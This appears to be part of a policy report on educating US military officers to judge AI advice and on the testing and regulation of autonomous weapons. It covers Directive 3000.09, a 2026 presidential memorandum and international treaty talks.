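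The cadets' lower rate of automation bias than the civilians' is encouraging for Lushenko's advice, because West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI. But nobody tested the cadets before and after that teaching, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that it caused the difference. West Point's selection of its students could also explain it, as could the timing, since the cadets took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was far more familiar.

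The task also favoured the human. A cadet could compare a tail with a picture in a few seconds, but an officer would find it harder to check a target that software has assembled from thousands of intercepts and images. The researchers left the harder rounds out of this analysis because participants had no way to verify the advice, yet those rounds are closer to the situation that worries critics of targeting software. A commander who wants human approval to be a real check has to give the approver training, independent information and the time to use it.

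### An education for each stage of a career

In 2023 Lushenko proposed that officers learn about AI continuously, with each stage building on the one before:

1. Before commissioning, students at the service academies and in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps learn the basic concepts.
2. Junior and mid-grade officers apply them in training, on deployment and at schools such as the Army's Command and General Staff College.
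3. Officers selected for the war colleges take up the conceptual and moral questions about using AI in combat, and what it is useful for.

Lushenko wants the Joint Staff J-7, the directorate that coordinates training and education across the US armed forces, to combine these stages into a single plan. Without coordination, a war college may have to teach colonels what a training set is before they can discuss whether an algorithm should advise on escalation. He expects the plan to require time and money and to face rivalry between the services. He asks for clear learning outcomes but does not list any or say how many hours each stage needs.

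He describes three ways schools already fit AI into a crowded curriculum. He states the drawbacks of only the last one, so the other entries in that column are inferences from his descriptions.

| Approach | Reach | Depth | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lesson within one course ("mile wide, inch deep") | Every student | Shallow | Little class time |
| Voluntary electives ("narrower and deeper") | A handful of officers | Considerable | Specialist teachers for small classes |
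| AI threaded through every course (the "golden thread") | Every student | Potentially considerable | Other content gives way, and teachers throughout the school need expertise |

The Army War College attempts the "golden thread" approach, which teaches AI within existing courses. This suits the questions Lushenko wants senior officers to consider, because officers would in practice meet those questions in courses on strategy or ethics. It is also the easiest approach to do badly, since a historian with no grounding in AI may just add a slide. Lushenko complains that the approaches compete, but a career-long plan could use all three. A single lesson may be enough for a first-year cadet, while the officers who will test or buy these systems need the electives.

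### Learning to plan without the machine

Lushenko gave his most detailed later advice on teaching in the 2024 podcast. He and his colleagues at the War College had split a class into three groups. One worked through military planning without AI, another used AI to check for anything it had missed, and the last used AI from the start to write a policy. Lushenko said that when the groups compared notes, they saw why they needed enough experience to "call BS" on what the AI produced. He recommended that officers at every rank from lieutenant to colonel learn to plan without AI before adding it. This lesson comes from a seminar discussion, and he gave no scores for the three plans. In his January 2026 article, he repeats the call for more testing and experiments but offers no new education plan.

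Lushenko wants to prevent de-skilling, the loss of abilities that people stop using. Sparrow pointed out that telling soldiers to check a machine's information is useless if they no longer practise the skills that checking requires. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), the staff-college instructors Ringquist and Thompson extend the point to moral judgment. They follow Aristotle in holding that people acquire practical wisdom by deliberating, so a commander who habitually defers to software may lose it even if the software's answers are good.

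Teachers already see signs of dependence on AI. Matthew Woessner watched students at the Army War College challenge their classmates freely but show "a strange type of deference" to AI on controversial issues. In *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom* (2025), he recommends that teachers have students critique AI answers in class and periodically test the students without AI. Devine and Graham (2026) report in *Change or Just Cheating* that officers increasingly delegate their thinking and assignments to AI despite restrictions. These are teachers' and students' impressions, not measurements, but they concern the mid-career and senior officers whom the West Point experiment left out.

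### What the schools have changed

Army schools have moved quickly towards hands-on use. In July 2025 the School of Advanced Military Studies at Fort Leavenworth ran its first practical AI module over three days, according to Soldier Systems Daily. In February 2026 War College faculty taught the Pennsylvania National Guard a two-day course on where AI can responsibly improve staff work (Smith, 2026, *AI education enhances workforce productivity*).

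The Command and General Staff College, also at Leavenworth, tried an AI-enabled wargame in November 2025. Students and instructors built it in just over a week, as Hauck (2026) describes in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*. The 32 players first received two hours of instruction on using AI, writing prompts and overriding the output. They then completed nine turns in a day, compared with the usual two or so in a game with dice. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) includes a proposal to make such games the default in all the college's planning exercises from the 2026–27 academic year.

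This is close to the mid-career stage of Lushenko's plan, although a few students and instructors started the wargame on their own initiative rather than through a joint programme. The faster pace let students explore more options, and Hauck also reports that the AI exposed blind spots in their plans. But two hours is little time to learn when to overrule a machine, and Hauck doesn't say how many errors the AI made or how many the students caught.

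### Why more trust is the wrong goal

The more educated officers in Lushenko's survey trusted AI less, and he suggested that greater knowledge raises questions about its merits and limits. If he is right about the cause, a good course on AI may lower trust, so a school that surveyed students before and after the course could not assume that a rise in trust meant success. Yet Lushenko sometimes encourages the view that more trust is better. He ended his 2023 plan with the hope of a military "ready and willing" to adopt AI.

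Experience can also lower trust for good reason. Lushenko cites research showing that users' high initial trust in AI erodes as they encounter its errors. In the podcast, Henschke warned against trust as an "unquestioning attitude" and compared the remedy to how armies learned to teach the laws of war, including when to question an order.

A better examination would give officers 20 sound and 20 faulty recommendations before the course and again after it. Suppose they accept 18 sound and 12 faulty recommendations before the course, and 17 sound and 4 faulty ones after it. Their correct decisions have risen from 26 out of 40 to 33, although they now accept 21 recommendations instead of 30 and a survey might well record a fall in trust. If the course had instead taught them to distrust the machine but not when to use it, they might have accepted only 5 sound recommendations and no faulty ones,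 for a score of 25, slightly worse than before.

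## Writing the safeguards into US policy and international rules

An officer who has learned when to overrule a program still depends on others to test it before it reaches the unit. The main US rule on testing autonomous weapons is DoD Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026. Lushenko and his co-authors had already pointed out gaps that a new version could close.

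### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* applies its standard of appropriate human judgment to the design of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and requires rigorous testing of their hardware and software.

Senior officials must usually review and approve a weapon that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, once before formal development begins and again before forces receive it. Some systems are exempt, including supervised defences that shoot down missiles heading for a ship or base. A drone that attacks only targets an operator has picked is also exempt because it counts as semi-autonomous.

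None of this bans autonomous weapons or requires a human in the loop. As Lawfare explains, the directive does not prohibit any type of system and only sets out which ones need extra scrutiny. Even specialists get this wrong. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the counter-drone office that Lushenko's task force has since replaced, said Pentagon policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls him "simply wrong". A former official whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 version recalls in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups seemed to think the department was stockpiling killer robots, while many insiders believed autonomous weapons were banned.

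Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the senior review has ever changed or stopped a weapon. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no program had met the criteria, or those that did had received waivers. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". The Pentagon has since said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

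### The update ordered in 2026

Trump's order is in the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive, and requires annual reviews after that. The memorandum's main aim is faster adoption of AI. It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That is closer to having a human on the loop than to having one approve each attack. The memorandum does not repeat the phrase "appropriate human judgment" or require the Pentagon to drop it.

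The deadline passed with no public sign of a new directive, so the January 2023 version still appears to be in force as of early December 2026. However, Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in March that a Pentagon AI memo from January had apparently removed the requirement for human judgment. A memo about adopting AI does not by itself amend a directive, and in July the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still described the requirement as established policy. Even so, an officer who has read both the directive and the memo could reasonably be unsure which to follow.

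Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on access for "any lawful use". OpenAI then reached an agreement that refers to existing policy requirements for human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Such a contract may offer less protection if the policy changes, unless it specifies the version in force at signing.

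Analysts disagree about how much the Pentagon should rewrite its definitions of autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours tightening the existing ones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition from the munition to the software that directs it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, published as the deadline arrived, argues that human control should be built into the systems themselves because better definitions would not be enough.

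The Pentagon has meanwhile set firm dates for expanding its autonomous forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating the new command's leader and October 2027 for the command to begin operations. The milestones Vincent reports also include career fields for robotics and new purchasing powers, but they do not include a revised directive.

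Congress could make the safeguards harder to remove. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the requirement for appropriate human judgment and the existing review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also require ways to stop a system, records of how it selected its targets, and a central database of failures and near misses. The bill would forbid AI from deciding on a nuclear launch, as Lushenko and his co-authors recommend, but would not forbid it from helping to choose nuclear targets. The committee still supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A lack of money may weaken the safeguards, because the Pentagon office that would check whether systems work in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

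### Explaining the policy and repairing it

Lushenko asks less of the government in his own articles than in the joint paper. In 2023 and 2024 he urged officials to explain where US policy meets international law and where it departs from it, partly because the officers he surveyed trusted regulated systems more. The 2025 joint paper criticises the directive itself for giving too little guidance on AI that changes. In his 2026 article, Lushenko writes more favourably about the directive and the US Political Declaration on military AI, a set of voluntary principles, and again asks for a better explanation of US policy.

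The positions are compatible, because someone can approve of a policy's principles and still find it short on detail. They call for different work, though, because lawyers and commanders can explain a policy, but if it lacks rules for when a retrained model needs new tests, engineers have to help fix it.

A candid explanation of the American standard would begin with the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid excessive civilian harm. US forces must follow it whatever weapon they use. No treaty sets a level of human control for autonomous weapons, so the American standard does not violate one, but many governments want a stricter standard. The explanation would also have to address awkward points, such as the directive's exclusion of mines. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, but the United States has not joined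 that treaty.

Officials could check whether the explanation worked by giving officers short cases before and after they read it. In one case, officers might have to say whether policy allows a weapon to attack without an operator's approval, the question Pelini got wrong.

The repair is harder. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the directive calls for review after updates to a model but does not define a "substantial" update, or say how often the military should re-evaluate a model that keeps learning. Suppose a drone's software recognises vehicles correctly in 95 of 100 desert tests. Its makers run a quick check after each update and repeat the full tests only if accuracy has dropped by two points since the previous version. Six updates that each cost one point would bring accuracy down to 89 without triggering a full test. If the makers compared each update with the last fully tested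 version instead, the second one would trigger it. (The figures are invented, but a revised directive would need a rule of about this precision.)

The five authors rate British guidance from 2024 more highly, which proposes certification, outside audits and a list of decisions that militaries must not delegate to machines. But it isn't binding, and it too leaves unresolved how to validate models that adapt.

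### Three systems under the AI-LAWS test

Applying such rules requires knowing which systems they cover. The joint paper's two-part test for AI-LAWS and the directive do not cover all the same systems, as three cases show.

| System | Needs machine learning? | Does the learning contribute to lethal force? | AI-LAWS? | Senior review under the directive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition with neural-network targeting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually, if it can select and attack targets without an operator |
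| Older radar-seeking munition, such as the Harpy | No | No | No | Probably, if the US were to develop one today |
| Planning assistant that recommends targets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The loitering munition meets both parts of the test whether it waits for approval or attacks by itself. This is an advantage over the directive, which requires senior review only if the munition can attack by itself, although its neural network could mistake a tractor for a tank in either case. It is less clear that the munition meets the first part when an operator can also steer it by hand, because it would still fly without its neural network. It is sensible to apply the test to the function that uses the AI. A munition that used AI only to keep its camera steady would then stay outside the category.

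The radar-seeking munition is not an AI-LAWS, though it would become one if engineers added a neural network to confirm targets by camera. Even without the network, it can do great harm because it cannot detect whether a radar stands beside a school. The five authors leave such predictable weapons to existing rules, so their test would have to supplement the directive rather than replace it.

The two approaches differ most on the planning assistant. The AI-LAWS test covers it directly, but the directive applies only to weapons, so a program that just gives commanders a list of targets probably falls outside it. The definition in CSIS's analysis, software that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", would not clearly include such a program either, because the commander still has to approve the list. Another sentence in the analysis is broader and would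 include any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill.

That breadth makes the checks harder to design. A program that schedules fuel deliveries fails the second part, but one that summarises intelligence reports for a targeting team might pass, and a large military could have hundreds of those. The military would need lighter checks for the summariser than for the munition, but the joint paper includes no method for setting the level of checks.

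### What a system would have to prove

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want four kinds of evidence on systems that meet the test:

- Benchmarks for the particular task, such as telling military from civilian trucks, in place of a general accuracy score.
- Stress tests in conditions that differ from the training data, including terrain, weather and attempts at deception.
- Audits of failures, to find out why the system went wrong and whether it will do so again.
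- Monitoring after deployment, because performance can decline as the enemy adapts or the software changes.

They prioritize performance in realistic conditions over explanations of how a model reaches its answers, because researchers have no settled way to judge such explanations for complex models. They also warn that testing can distort a system. If developers train a model on many landscapes, including tropical ones, but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe, it may get better there and worse in the tropics.

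A system must complete about 300 independent trials without a mistake before testers can be 95 percent confident that it errs less than once in 100 uses. If it makes one mistake, they need about 470 trials. Testing it on four kinds of terrain would take at least 1,200 trials, and repeating them after weekly updates would take more than 62,000 a year. Testers can run most of these in simulation, provided it resembles the battlefield. No military will repeat every test after every change, so the lack of a definition for a "substantial" update matters a great deal.

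NSPM-11 ordered work in this direction, giving the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI and calling for a test range for national security uses. It also ordered a common AI curriculum that includes the technology's limits, which is close to what Lushenko has asked for since 2023. But publishing the testing methods is optional, and other governments can't adopt them without seeing them.

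### A standards body, a treaty or existing law

The five authors propose that countries share standards through a voluntary consortium, which would revise them continually, much as engineers revise internet protocols. Member states would help write the standards. They would not first have to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon, a dispute that has delayed regulation for years, and they could keep sensitive details secret because each government would test its own systems. Every military also has a selfish reason to take part, since a weapon that hits the wrong target wastes ammunition and may kill people on its own side.

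The consortium's secrecy makes it attractive but also weakens it. The authors suggest that it could verify compliance and help certify systems, but it could verify little if governments ran the tests themselves and reported only the successful ones. Members would at least have to show one another their failure records or let outsiders watch some of the trials.

Human Rights Watch wants a binding treaty instead. It called the revised directive an inadequate answer to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Better testing would address only some of these problems. Even if a drone identified enemy soldiers perfectly, people could still object that no machine should decide to kill a person. The events of 2026 add a practical argument for a treaty, which would be harder to abandon than a standard that another administration can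 rewrite in 90 days.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that new rules are needed now. Ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years ago and killed at least two combatants, and such weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. But a treaty could not bind countries that refused to join, and inspectors could not tell from a munition's exterior whether its software waits for human approval.

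Defenders of the existing rules point out that the law of armed conflict already covers every weapon. A commander who releases an untested drone over a crowded town may already be breaking it, whatever software the drone runs. New limits could also leave a force helpless when an enemy jams its radio links, and the war in Ukraine has shown how often that happens to remotely piloted drones. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that some US defence leaders say the country may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. This is a good argument against a total ban but a weaker defence of present practice, because the Pentagon publishes too little about its reviews for anyone to judge whether they work.

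A government can pursue more than one of these. The five authors want a binding ban on AI control of nuclear launch, and they reject a fixed treaty only for setting test standards. That division makes sense because a prohibition can stay the same for decades, but a treaty cannot be revised quickly enough to include the tests each new model needs. The United States could also adopt the Senate committee's rules without waiting for any other country.

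### The international talks in late 2026

The Political Declaration is the loosest of the international arrangements. The United States launched it in February 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. States that endorse it promise to test military AI and to train its users to resist automation bias, so it supports much of what Lushenko recommends. It has no means of enforcement, and it is unclear how actively the Trump administration still promotes it. The REAIM summits have also produced only voluntary commitments.

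Talks on a binding instrument take place at the United Nations in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. At a March 2026 session of government experts, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of meaningful human control or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute.

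The draft rules have since become weaker. By late September they no longer required a human to check a target before a strike, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ* (2026), whose headline attributes the change to the United States and Russia. The convention's members were due to decide at a review conference in mid-November whether to negotiate a treaty. As of early December, it is unclear whether they agreed to. If they did, the negotiators will have to decide early whether to restore the human check.
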